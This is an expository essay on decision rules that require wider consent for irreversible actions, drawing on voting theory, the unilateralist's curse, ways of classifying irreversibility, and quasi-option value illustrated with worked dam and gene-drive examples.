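# Decision rules that require broader consent for irreversible actions

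## What a two-tier consent rule is and where the idea came from

A two-tier consent rule requires more people to agree to an irreversible action than to a reversible one. The lower tier lets a single actor take a reversible action. The upper tier requires a large share of the people concerned to agree before anyone takes an irreversible action. The elements of such a rule come from economics, political theory and philosophy.

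Two invented examples show why it matters whether an action can be reversed. In the first, a river town puts up a flood barrier made of removable panels. If the panels push water onto the next town's fields, a crew can take them down, and the town loses some wages and its neighbor loses a harvest. In the second, a laboratory releases mosquitoes that carry a gene drive, a technique that makes nearly all offspring inherit an altered gene instead of the usual half. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, name a possible benefit, mosquitoes that can no longer spread malaria, and a possible harm to genetic diversity. If the harm proves larger than the benefit, nobody can collect the mosquitoes. Bostrom and his colleagues also describe Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in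 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Any single consent rule handles one of these cases badly. If each town and laboratory may act alone, the town can put up its barrier before the next flood, but the most optimistic laboratory decides about the mosquitoes for everyone. Requiring all the neighbours to agree puts a check on the laboratory, but it also lets one neighbour who objects to the view delay the town's barrier.

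### The terms

The status quo is the situation that continues if nobody acts. An initiative right is the power to start an action without anyone else's agreement; Austin had one. A veto right is the power to stop an action that others want. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has a veto right over every non-procedural resolution.

Initiative and veto rights are extreme cases of a threshold, the share or number of voters who must agree before an action may go ahead. Among ten actors, a threshold of one gives each of them an initiative right, and a threshold of ten gives each of them a veto right. Most voting rules lie in between. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) defines a supermajority rule as one that changes the status quo only if some proportion above one half votes for change. A threshold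 can also exist without being written into a statute. Messner and Polborn cite the economist Gordon Tullock's estimate that the ordinary process of changing the law in the United States, with its several hurdles, is roughly equivalent to requiring a 60 percent majority in a single house elected by proportional representation.

Every threshold lets some harmful actions through and blocks some beneficial ones. Economists have argued about how to weigh these two kinds of mistake since at least 1962, when James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out that a bare majority can pass a bad project by making the minority pay part of the cost, while under unanimity only projects that harm nobody pass. Joel Guttman replied in 1998 that unanimity also rejects many projects that harm a few people slightly and help the rest a great deal. He showed that simple majority minimizes the sum of both kinds of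 mistake in a symmetric setting, where the chances and sizes of gains mirror those of losses.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at an acceptable cost within the time that matters, even if undoing them is physically possible. The undo cost is whatever it takes to restore the earlier situation, including permanent losses such as the harvest in the flooded fields. Even the barrier is not perfectly reversible, because removing it has a small undo cost.

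### Three rules compared

In an invented example, ten actors consider a proposed action. Each has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether it does more good than harm, and their errors are independent. The table shows the chance that the action goes ahead. Under the two-tier rule in the last row, any one actor may take a reversible action, but all ten must agree to an irreversible one.

| Rule | Good, reversible | Bad, reversible | Good, irreversible | Bad, irreversible |
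|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | Almost certain | 65%, then undone at a cost | Almost certain | 65%, and it stays |
| All must agree | 35% | Almost zero | 35% | Almost zero |
| Two tiers | Almost certain | 65%, then undone at a cost | 35% | Almost zero |

The 65 percent is the chance that at least one of ten judges, each right 90 percent of the time, makes a mistake about a bad action (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 35 percent is the chance that all ten are right about a good one (0.9¹⁰). The two-tier rule removes the worst outcome in the table, a bad action that can't be undone, and still allows the good reversible projects, but it also refuses about two thirds of the good irreversible actions.

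Unanimity is stricter than the upper tier needs to be, though. With a threshold of seven out of ten, about 99 percent of good actions pass, and only about nine in a million bad ones do. On the arithmetic alone, there is no reason not to require seven of ten for the flood barrier too. The case for a looser lower tier has to rest on what the example leaves out. Collecting seven signatures takes time, people withhold consent for private advantage, and some facts come to light only when somebody tries the thing. Messner and Polborn describe a model of this last problem by Bruno Strulovici, in which voters learn whether they gain from a reversible project only while it runs. The example also makes the generous assumption that errors are independent. Ten actors who have all read the same flawed report will tend to make the same mistake, and then the seventh signature adds little.

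Many countries already have rules with two tiers, but they mostly sort decisions by importance. *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity* (Pongou and Tondji, 2020) describes a general view that policies of different complexity or importance call for different voting rules. Amending the German constitution, the Basic Law, takes two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the two legislative chambers, yet a later two-thirds majority can usually reverse the amendment. Ordinary legislation can commit a country to nuclear power, and *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae, 2017), a study of reversibility in democratic theory, points out that the waste then needs proper storage for ten thousand years, even if the country gives up nuclear power in the meantime. Importance and irreversibility overlap, but some decisions would fall into a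 different tier depending on which of the two the rule uses.

There is no settled rule for referendums on leaving a political union. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, note that the United Kingdom in 2016, Scotland in 2014 and Quebec in 1995 all used a simple majority, while Montenegro in 2006 required 55 percent. An opinion article on the British vote, the Inquirer's *Britain’s democratic failure*, claimed that most countries require a supermajority for nation-defining decisions, but its writer asked several leading political scientists and learned that there was no academic consensus. Rogoff (2024), in *Britain’s Democratic Failure*, still favours a supermajority for such votes, arguing that a mandate for radical change should survive the normal swings of election results. Because this argument is about unstable majorities, it would also apply, with less force, to a radical change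 that a country could easily reverse.

### Stronger reasons, delay and wider consent

People who want more caution about irreversible acts may mean that such acts need stronger reasons, that they should be delayed, or that more people should agree to them. These claims are often made together, but they need different support.

The demand for stronger reasons concerns how good the case for a decision must be. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's book on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, starts from the intuition that losing an asset for good deserves more caution than losing one that can be recreated, and turns it into a test. A conventional analysis approves clearing a forest if the expected benefits of farming exceed those of preservation. If waiting is possible, clearing must also beat the expected value of keeping the forest for now and choosing later, which is harder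 whenever the later choice is worth having.

According to the OECD, there is nothing to gain by waiting if nobody can resolve the ignorance. If two more seasons of cage trials would show whether the laboratory's gene drive can cross into a neighbouring species, the laboratory has a reason to wait for the results. But if only a release could answer the question, the laboratory would learn nothing by waiting and must decide on the reasons it already has, counting the possible permanent harm in full.

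Neither claim is about how many people must agree. A landowner can demand excellent evidence and wait a decade for it without consulting anyone, while a parliament can unanimously approve an irreversible scheme in one afternoon for poor reasons. An argument for stronger reasons and delay supports wider consent only if it includes a further premise about people. That premise might be that separate judges make separate mistakes, so their agreement is evidence, or that a small group will shift burdens onto everyone else. It might also be that those who must live with a result permanently have a right to a say in it, whether or not their say improves the decision.

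Under the standard assumptions, a single decision-maker always benefits from the chance to wait and learn. Gersbach (1993), in *Environmental Preservation and Majority Decisions*, showed that under the same assumptions this chance can have a negative value for a majority of voters, or even for all of them, because what each person gains from new information depends on how the others will use it. A majority that takes future information into account therefore sometimes votes for irreversible development.

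A good case for wider consent may also have little to do with irreversibility. In Messner and Polborn's model, a supermajority is the best rule for an irreversible project, and the case for it is stronger when voters may be able to repeal the project later. They explain that a high threshold selects projects whose winners gain more than the losers lose, which is useful whether or not the project can be repealed. Moldovanu and Rosar's result is much more favorable to two tiers. They find that simple majority is best when both options are reversible, and that a supermajority can do better when one of them is not. The results differ partly because the models make different assumptions. Moldovanu and Rosar choose payoffs so that, when both options are reversible, whatever the majority prefers in a given period is also best for society as a whole. Messner and Polborn let the size of gains and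 losses vary from project to project, so a majority can want something that does more harm than good. They also apply the same high threshold to repeal, which makes a project that voters could in principle end much harder to end in practice. A defender of two tiers therefore has to justify the low threshold for reversible actions as well as the high one for irreversible actions.

### A short history

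The formal study of irreversible choice began in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) addressed a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain. Their article and one by Claude Henry from the same year introduced quasi-option value, the added value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before anyone must make it. Related ideas in law are precaution, the duty to guard against harm before the proof is complete, and responsibility towards future generations, which Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law gives as a reason for protecting the natural foundations of life.

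In West Germany in the 1980s, the question became one of democratic legitimacy. Guggenberger and Offe's *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the limits of majority democracy", 1984) collected essays on what a majority may decide. One of them, Bobbio's *Die Mehrheitsregel* (1984), covers the limits and paradoxes of majority rule. Andrae later restated a central idea of that debate, that majority rule is legitimate only if today's minority can revise the decision when it becomes the majority.

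Gersbach's 1993 article combined the economic idea that waiting has value with the political question of who decides, and the voting models of Messner and Polborn and of Moldovanu and Rosar continue that work. Bostrom and colleagues took a different approach and described the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful actions happen too often. They add that the problem is worse for irreversible actions, but a milder form remains for reversible ones because people waste resources undoing each other's mistakes. Recent philosophical writing on the long-term future adds a concern about lock-in, a state of affairs that is very unlikely to change for a very long time once it is reached.

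### Why a long future raises the stakes

The harm from a mistake depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a bad irreversible action does one unit of harm a year. Wrongly approving it does 100 units of harm over a century and 10,000 over ten thousand years. Now suppose voters wrongly refuse an action that would bring one unit of benefit a year, but accept it when it comes up again ten years later. They lose 10 units of benefit, however long the future is.

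This argument has two weaknesses. First, many economists discount the future, counting each period a little less than the one before. An endless loss of one unit a year then adds up to 100 units with a yearly discount factor of 0.99, and to 1,000 with a factor of 0.999, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number people disagree about. Second, the argument relies on the proposal coming back. If the opportunity disappears after the refusal, the refusal is also irreversible, and the loss from it grows just as fast with the length of the future.

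Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It could put irreversible steps within reach of more actors, and in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the chance that somebody takes a harmful step rises with the number who can take it alone. It could also make political arrangements last longer. Regimes have often ended because the people who enforced them died, quarrelled or changed their minds, and a government that could hand enforcement to machines would depend less on those people. How likely either development is remains a matter of judgment. If both happened, a single actor's mistake could affect far more people, for far longer, than Austin's release of rabbits did.

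## Deciding which actions count as irreversible

A two-tier rule protects against permanent mistakes only if somebody puts each proposal in the right tier before anyone acts on it. That requires a definition of irreversibility, and many people use the word without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened 996 scientific articles and found 91 that made substantive use of the concept. Of these, 74.7 percent gave no explicit definition, and almost a fifth left the time scale unclear or omitted it. Specialists working on the same problem may understand each other anyway, but a voting rule needs an explicit definition because a project's supporters and opponents have opposite reasons for choosing a meaning.

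### Impossible to undo, too costly to undo, irreplaceable

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and considers whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative. This matters for a consent rule because engineers can often settle whether an action is irreversible when that is a question of fact, but when it is a question of value, people who already disagree about the project will disagree about this too.

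If an action counts as irreversible only when it is physically impossible to undo, then either every action requires broader consent or none does. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that time runs in one direction, so a person who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon forever. By contrast, Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, cite Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001) for the point that people could in principle undo the effects of any change with enough time, energy and resources. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, responds to the objection that such problems make the notion of irreversibility useless. He offers reasons for avoiding some irreversible losses, among them keeping options open and duties to future generations. A workable definition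 has to pick out the losses to which such reasons apply.

A more useful test is whether undoing the action costs too much. Sunstein observes that people can often return developed land to its original state, and even restore lost forests, if they are willing to pay. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end. The paper measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. Mielniczuk and Pi (2016), in *Reversal Costs*, hold that such costs are in the background of all decision-making. If that is right, a two-tier rule has to divide a continuous scale at some point, and two nearly identical projects on either side of that point will need very different amounts of support. Raising the required support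 gradually with the cost of undoing the action would avoid this jump, but it would give the parties a reason to dispute every cost estimate instead of only those near the dividing point.

Economists who study investment use a related meaning, in which an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money that the investor can't recover. Sunstein's examples include advertising and office equipment, which resells for much less than it cost, while buying a bond is reversible. Under this definition, a company would need broad consent to buy a van. The obvious fix is to leave out losses that fall only on whoever chose to act. If the company wastes its own money on the van, nobody else has a claim to be consulted.

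Some losses remain even after a restoration that everyone can afford. Sunstein reports a view from environmental ethics that an artificial watercourse cannot adequately replace a wild river, because people value the river partly for its origin and history. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, argues that utilitarianism, which judges acts by the well-being they produce, cannot justify preserving an object that is irreplaceable because of its history. Pols and Romijn give the example of a sacred grove. Planting new trees replaces the shade and timber, but a community that values the grove for itself may not regard the loss as repaired. Such things still do not have infinite value. Sunstein points out that people will pay only so much to protect an endangered species.

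The cost of undoing an action is the best starting point for a consent rule because people can estimate and check it. If that cost left out permanent losses, a developer could destroy a grove, pay for saplings and call the action reversible.

### A test with four questions

Verbruggen assesses reversibility by the duration of the impacts, the revoking costs and how far a substitute can stand in for what is gone. Pols and Romijn add that a change is always reversible or irreversible for someone in particular. Together they suggest four questions about any proposed action:

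- How long would it take to undo?
- What would undoing it cost?
- Who is able to undo it?
- What would stay lost afterwards?

Deciding whether an effect is irreversible requires choosing a time horizon. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political time horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Damage that heals in three centuries would count as permanent on the political horizon but temporary on the ethical one. A consent rule has some reason to use the shorter horizon, because the people who voted on an action cannot correct an effect that outlasts them all.

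Asking who can undo an action prevents the common evasion of calling harm reversible because it could be undone in principle. Pols and Romijn describe a community whose fertile soil erodes quickly. The erosion may be physically reversible, or brief by geological standards, but that doesn't help the farmers if they can't reverse it themselves within a human lifetime. A national government might have the money and machinery to reverse it. Whether the erosion then counts as reversible should depend on whether the government has bound itself to pay, since a government that can pay but won't is no help to the farmers. Earlier events can also change the answer. Pols and Romijn note that a community can afford less restoration after a financial setback, so harm it could once have repaired becomes nearly irreversible even though the harm is no larger.

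The table applies the questions to five cases. The entries are rough judgements for illustration.

| Action | Time to undo | Cost | Who can undo it | What stays lost | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large dam | Years to remove, longer for the river to recover | High, but a state could pay | The owner or the state | Flooded homes and graves, and any species that lived only there | Upper |
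| Releasing a gene drive | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly nobody | The unaltered wild population | Upper |
| Passing an ordinary statute | Months | Usually modest | The legislature | What people lost while it was in force | Lower, with exceptions |
| Wiping out a species | No known way back | No sum is enough at present | Nobody | The species and its role in its habitat | Upper |
| Executing a prisoner | Never | No sum is enough | Nobody | A life | Upper |

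The dam is the hardest of these to classify. A proposer could truthfully tell voters that crews can take a dam down. The case for the upper tier depends on what the reservoir would flood in the valley behind the dam. If it would cover only rough pasture, the dam might belong in the lower tier.

Statutes are difficult to classify because repealing a law doesn't necessarily undo its effects. *Irreversible onehit and reversible sustaining causation*, a paper in the philosophy of science, discusses how English spread as the main international language, partly through British and American influence. A decline in that influence would probably not displace English, at least in the short run, because changing to another language is expensive. A statute that imposed a single language in schools could have similarly lasting effects. One vote can repeal a statute that permits the death penalty, but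 repeal can't bring back anyone already executed. An assessor therefore has to consider what people will do under a statute before anyone could repeal it.

Permanence alone can't be enough to put an action in the upper tier. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precaution, and he describes irreversibility as a kind of amplifier of harm. He also counts deaths from air pollution as irreversible losses. By that reasoning, building almost any new road is irreversible, because someone will eventually die on it. Sunstein's earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out separate precautionary principles for irreversible harms and for catastrophic ones, but a consent rule that exempts ordinary activities must require both that the loss is permanent and that it exceeds a minimum size.

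Setting that minimum is also difficult because people disagree about whether the action is harmful at all. Pols and Romijn point out that irreversible changes, such as education, can be good. An assessor who first had to decide whether a project was beneficial would be making the decision that the rule reserves for the voters. The assessor can avoid this by estimating the permanent loss on the assumption that the project's serious critics are right. A gene drive that might save many lives would still go to the upper tier, where the voters would weigh that benefit.

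### Reachability

Computer scientists call an earlier situation reachable if some sequence of available actions leads back to it. An assessor can score the degree of reachability as γⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of years in which anyone could restore the earlier situation and γ is a yearly discount factor between 0 and 1. If there is no way back, the score is zero. With γ at 0.97, an action that takes ten years to undo scores 0.74, and one that takes two hundred years scores 0.002. The assessor could then send every action below some score to the upper tier.

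The score should also account for changes that would happen anyway. If a river is about to wash away a sandbank, a builder who removes it a month earlier has closed off very few options. The score can correct for this by comparing reachability after the action with what it would have been if nobody had acted.

The formula is precise, but someone must first list the available actions, which differ between a village and a national government, and decide how finely to describe a situation. If the description includes the date, no earlier situation is reachable and every action scores zero, which is Sunstein's tennis problem again. If it includes only functions, such as timber and shade, the replanted grove counts as the old one. The basic formula also ignores money, so a restoration that would bankrupt a country scores the same as a cheap one that takes equally long.

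### How the sorting goes wrong

Interested parties can best influence which consent tier applies by choosing how to describe an action. Sunstein shows that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people characterize it. For example, a decision to build a highway in May is final as far as May is concerned, though a later government can remove the highway. A logging company will describe its road as temporary, while opponents will describe it as the end of an untouched forest. Both descriptions may be accurate, and each favours the tier that its author wants.

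Outsiders may be unable to say who is right. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if something can be done about it but not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. Only the community around the sacred grove can say whether new trees would repair the loss. Its members also have the most to gain from saying no, whether they revere the grove or want a better price for the land.

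Small steps can cause a different kind of error, even when everyone is honest. In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) model actions that bring immediate benefits while their effects accumulate. Once the accumulated stock passes a tipping point, whose location is unknown, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe rises. An assessor who examines each action on its own may find none of them irreversible.

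An action can become more dangerous each time it is repeated, as an invented example shows. A forest has 100 plots, and its animals will die out once loggers have cleared some critical number of them, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The first clearing has a 1 percent chance of being the fatal one. If loggers have cleared 50 plots without disaster, the next clearing has a 2 percent chance, and after 90 it has a 10 percent chance. The ninety-first clearing is ten times as risky as the first, even though it is the same action and the previous ninety were safe. To account for this, the assessor has to count what others have already done and treat a series of similar projects as one proposal. This also stops a developer from dividing a large project into parts that each look harmless.

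Even rare errors matter when there are many proposals. Suppose each catastrophic proposal has a 1 percent chance of being classed as reversible, and the errors are independent. Among 100 such proposals, the chance that at least one is put in the lower tier is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. To bring that below 5 percent, the assessor could misclassify only about one catastrophic proposal in 2,000. If the errors are not independent, because the assessor falls for the same misleading argument every time it appears, they will cluster. That makes it more likely that all 100 proposals are classified correctly, but also more likely that several are misclassified.

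Misclassification can also remove the protection that a high threshold gives. With the ten judges in the earlier example, about nine bad actions in a million pass a threshold of seven, compared with 65 percent when any one judge may act. If 1 percent of bad irreversible actions are mistakenly put in the lower tier, where one judge is enough, about 0.65 percent of all bad irreversible actions will be taken as a result. That is about seven hundred times as many as the voters would approve by error at the threshold of seven. Halving the rate of misclassification would nearly halve the total, while raising the threshold from seven to ten would have almost no effect on it.

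### Who decides on the label

These problems support a doubt that Messner and Polborn raise in passing. In their model, the best majority rule depends on a project's type, meaning how much the winners gain compared with what the losers lose, but they assume a single rule for all projects. They write that a constitution with a different threshold for each type would typically not be feasible, because of problems of verification and unavoidable conflicts of interpretation. Applying their doubt to reversibility extends it beyond what they meant by type. Reversibility is probably somewhat easier to verify, since an engineer can estimate the time and expense of removing a dam, while gains and losses depend largely on what each voter privately feels. But what would stay lost after the dam was removed is as hard to verify as anything in their model.

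Leaving the label to the voters would make matters worse. In the example with ten actors, where upper-tier actions need seven votes, four opponents can block any action in that tier. If four votes are also enough to label an action irreversible, any four opponents can move a project they dislike into the upper tier and then block it. Every project with at least four opponents would then be subject to the seven-vote rule, whether or not it is irreversible. If labelling takes six votes instead, five supporters of a catastrophic action can prevent the label, and then one of them can act alone. The rule works only if the voters label honestly, or if somebody with less interest in the outcome does it for them.

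One alternative is a written list. The founders of a rule could name gene drive releases, executions and the destruction of a species' last habitat, and nobody would need to argue about whether those actions count. But a list leaves out inventions that its writers didn't foresee, which may be the most dangerous cases. A general standard applied by a court or an expert panel can cover new cases, but it gives whoever applies it a great deal of power. Guillouet and Martimort assume that constitutions cannot specify a policy for every contingency, so authority passes to decision-makers who can observe the accumulated stock. In their model, these decision-makers hold biased beliefs, which makes society worse off. A short list combined with a panel for everything else would at least keep the panel's biases out of the clearest cases.

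The assessment also has to come early. The National Environmental Policy Act in the United States requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed action, and Sunstein reports that courts have required this analysis before an agency makes such commitments. In a 1989 case Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it. A panel that reviews a dam when it is already half built may therefore be too late to affect the decision.

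### Where to put doubtful cases

Before an American court grants a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until the court has heard the full case, it asks whether the activity threatens irreparable harm. Sunstein recounts that for many years some federal appeals courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable, which amounts to placing doubtful cases in the upper tier. The courts made exceptions where stopping the activity could itself do irreparable damage, as when blocking a logging road would have kept crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms in each case. But it added that environmental injury is often permanent or at least long-lasting, and that when such injury is likely, the balance will usually favour an injunction.

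A presumption in favour of caution can make sense when the future is long. In the earlier example, wrongly approving a permanent harm loses 10,000 units, while wrongly refusing a good action for ten years loses 10. Suppose the upper tier stops every harmful action and delays every good one by ten years, while the lower tier lets everything through. A doubtful action is then better placed in the upper tier if the chance that it is both harmful and permanent exceeds about 0.1 percent. If the harm lasts only a century and the loss is 100 units, the threshold rises to about 9 percent. Both thresholds assume that a refused project can be proposed again later.

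Another drawback of sending every doubtful case to a wider vote is the number of proposals voters must review. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are irreversible and that 5 percent of the rest look doubtful. Voters would then receive about 50 reversible proposals along with the 10 irreversible ones, so five out of six would not need broader consent. About 940 projects would still go ahead freely, which is far better than requiring broad consent for everything. But voters who spend most of their time on false alarms may stop reading the proposals carefully.

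A rebuttable presumption of irreversibility would reduce false alarms. Doubtful actions would start in the upper tier, and the proposer could move one down by showing that somebody can undo it, has the money to do so and has promised to. For many projects, a small trial would supply most of the evidence. The river town could install three of its removable panels and take them out again while its neighbours watched. The laboratory could not test its gene drive this way, because a trial outside the cage might itself be irreversible.

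## How much it is worth to wait before an irreversible step

If the laboratory waits for more cage trials of its gene drive, it delays any benefit from the release. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the trials are to change the laboratory's decision and how much harm a mistaken release would do. Economists have a method for calculating this, which they can also use to identify cases in which waiting is pointless.

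### A dam, now or later

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows how to calculate quasi-option value, a concept that Arrow and Fisher, Claude Henry and Michael Hanemann developed. Conventional cost-benefit analysis leaves this value out because it compares acting now only with never acting.

In an invented example, a government can dam a river in this decade or the next. Building now brings 10 units of benefit in the first decade. After that, the dam brings either a gain of 100 units if the river's fish adapt or a loss of 80 if the fishery collapses, with equal probability. Biologists will know which to expect by the start of the second decade, whether or not the dam has been built. Never building brings zero, and all figures are in present values.

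| What the government does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Builds now | 10 + ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 | 20 |
| Waits, then builds without consulting the biologists | ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 | 10 |
| Waits, then builds only if the fish will adapt | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 | 50 |

The government can expect 50 if it waits and listens to the biologists, compared with 20 if it builds the dam at once. Waiting gives up the first decade's 10 units but avoids an even chance of losing 80. Under the conventional analysis, the government would build at once, because 20 is more than zero.

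The quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth when the decision-maker will use the news than when they will ignore it. Here it is 50 − 10, or 40. Traeger writes this as QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), where 0 means that nobody builds in the first period, *l* marks a decision-maker who expects to learn, and *p* marks one who can postpone the project but expects no news. The quasi-option value is never negative for a single decision-maker, because they can disregard useless news.

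### When crews can remove the dam

Now suppose crews could remove the dam at the start of the second decade, before the fishery collapses, at a cost of *r*, including permanent losses such as homes under the reservoir. Building now would then bring 10 units, plus an even chance of gaining 100 or losing *r*, for an expected value of 60 − *r*/2. This is more than the 50 from waiting if *r* is below 20, so the government should build now if removal costs 5 and wait if it costs 60. If removal costs more than 80, the government would do better to leave the dam standing and accept the damage, so building now is worth 20, as in the irreversible case.

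The same calculation therefore supports going ahead when an action is cheap to undo and holding back when it is not. It reduces to a short comparison. A decision-maker who would otherwise go ahead should wait if

*s* × *p* × *c* > *g*

where *g* is the benefit lost by waiting, *p* is the chance that the project turns out badly, *c* is the cost of having acted in that case, and *s* is the chance that the truth comes out in the meantime. The cost *c* is either the undo cost or the lasting harm, whichever is smaller. For the irreversible dam, the left side is 1 × ½ × 80, or 40, and the right side is 10. The 100 units of possible benefit don't appear because the government collects them whether it builds now or later.

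The comparison also gives a way to divide the continuous scale of undo costs used in the classification of actions. For a decision about timing, the dividing point is an undo cost of *g*/(*s* × *p*), which is 20 for this dam but would be different for another project. A rule of waiting before every irreversible action would sometimes be wrong. If the chance of a collapse were 10 percent instead of 50, the government should build at once even if nobody could ever remove the dam, because the expected loss of 8 is smaller than the 10 units it would give up by waiting.

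A long future changes the result by raising *c*. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a project would do one unit of harm every year, and each year of delay loses one unit of benefit. If the harm would last ten thousand years, waiting another year is worthwhile if the chance of getting an answer that year is above 1 percent. If the harm would last only a century, waiting another year would just break even if the answer were certain to arrive, and would otherwise be a net loss. These figures leave out discounting, which would narrow the gap between the two cases.

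### Quasi-option value and the option to invest

Investors face a similar problem when deciding whether to build a factory that they could not resell. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck measure the value of being able to wait as the value of the best plan when the investor may wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when the investor must act now or never. For the dam, this is 50 − 20 = 30, compared with a quasi-option value of 40.

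The relation between quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value caused confusion for some years. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how they are related. Traeger reports that Fisher tried to show in 2000 that they were equivalent, and that Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they were not. In Traeger's account, quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to postpone, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much more someone who will learn can get by postponing than by acting now or dropping the project.

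Quasi-option value alone isn't enough to decide whether to wait. Traeger adds a third quantity, the simple option value, which is the value of being able to carry out the project later even without any new information. His rule is to act now only if the project's net present value is greater than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. The dam's net present value is 20, which is less than the sum of its quasi-option value of 40 and its simple option value of 10, so the government should wait.

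One of Traeger's examples shows that a positive quasi-option value does not always justify delay. A project costs 1 unit and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its net present value is 1. Postponing it by one period multiplies both the cost and the benefit by a discount factor. If that factor is 0.9, the quasi-option value is 0.45 and the simple option value is 0.9. Their sum is greater than the net present value of 1, so the decision-maker should wait. If the factor is 0.6, the two values are 0.3 and 0.6. Their sum is only 0.9, so the decision-maker should act now, even though learning would be worth something.

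The most the government should pay to delay the dam is the Dixit-Pindyck value of 30. Suppose a delay would require paying the contractors 35 units in compensation. An official who measured the worth of waiting by the quasi-option value of 40 would agree to pay, but waiting would then bring 50 − 35, or 15, which is less than the 20 from building now. The same limit of 30 applies to funding the biologists' research if the findings would not arrive without it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) likewise distinguishes the option value in Arrow, Fisher and Henry's work from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

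### What kind of news makes waiting worthwhile

The dam example assumes that the biologists are certain to have an answer. If the chance of an answer is *s*, waiting is worth 10 + 40*s*, which is more than 20 only if *s* is above one quarter. An agency that asks for a delay should therefore be able to name the study it is waiting for and the date its results are due.

The news must also arrive with time, whether or not the project goes ahead. Arrow and Fisher's original model assumes this, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, call the assumption "independent learning". If biologists could find out how the fish respond only by watching them live with a dam, a government that waited would know no more in the second decade than it does now. Waiting would be worth 10 and building now 20, so the government should build now, even though the dam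 is permanent and might destroy the fishery.

The gene drive raises the same difficulty if only a release could show how it behaves in the wild. But having nothing to learn by waiting is not a reason to act. If the possible loss from the dam were 150 instead of 80, building now would have an expected value of −15, and the government should reject the project whether or not it expects to learn anything.

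The decision-maker must also be willing to act on the new information, and the information must be reliable enough to act on. If the ministry would build the dam whatever the biologists found, perhaps because it had promised jobs to the district, the quasi-option value would be zero. It would also be zero if the forecast were too unreliable to justify changing the decision. Suppose the biologists' forecast is right with probability *q*, whichever outcome is coming. When *q* is below about 56 percent, the government should build even after a bad forecast, so the forecast has no value. Above that level, waiting is worth 90*q* − 40, which exceeds the 20 from building now only if *q* is more than two thirds.

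### When better science justifies less caution

When the choice is between acting irreversibly and waiting, expecting to learn more strengthens the case for waiting. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares decision-makers who face the same uncertainty today but expect different amounts of news before their next decision. In its model, one source of news is more informative than another if everyone who might use it would be at least as well off with it. More informative news raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of acting unchanged, because someone who has already acted can no longer use it. Anyone who would wait for one study would therefore also wait for a more informative one.

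The answer also holds for one kind of decision that is a matter of degree. Epstein describes a planner who can pave any share of a region's farmland for highways but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The more informative the news the planner expects, the less land the planner paves at first. The extra information matters only if it helps the planner tell whether more highways will be needed. If every possible report would lead the planner to pave more land later, less detailed reports would not change how much to pave today.

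In Epstein's savings model, people who will soon know more about investment returns may spend more now, even though spending wealth is irreversible in the sense that it reduces what they can do later. Knowing more will help them invest better, so they have less reason to worry about the future. Whether this outweighs the benefit of keeping their options open depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike proportional swings in consumption. The prospect of better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below one, reduces it if it is above one, and has no effect if it is exactly one.

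Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar ambiguity in a model closer to environmental policy. People consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up, as with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or exposure to asbestos. Today's consumption limits tomorrow's choices and also adds directly to tomorrow's damage. Gollier and his colleagues compare two societies that face the same risk, one of which expects scientists to learn more about it.

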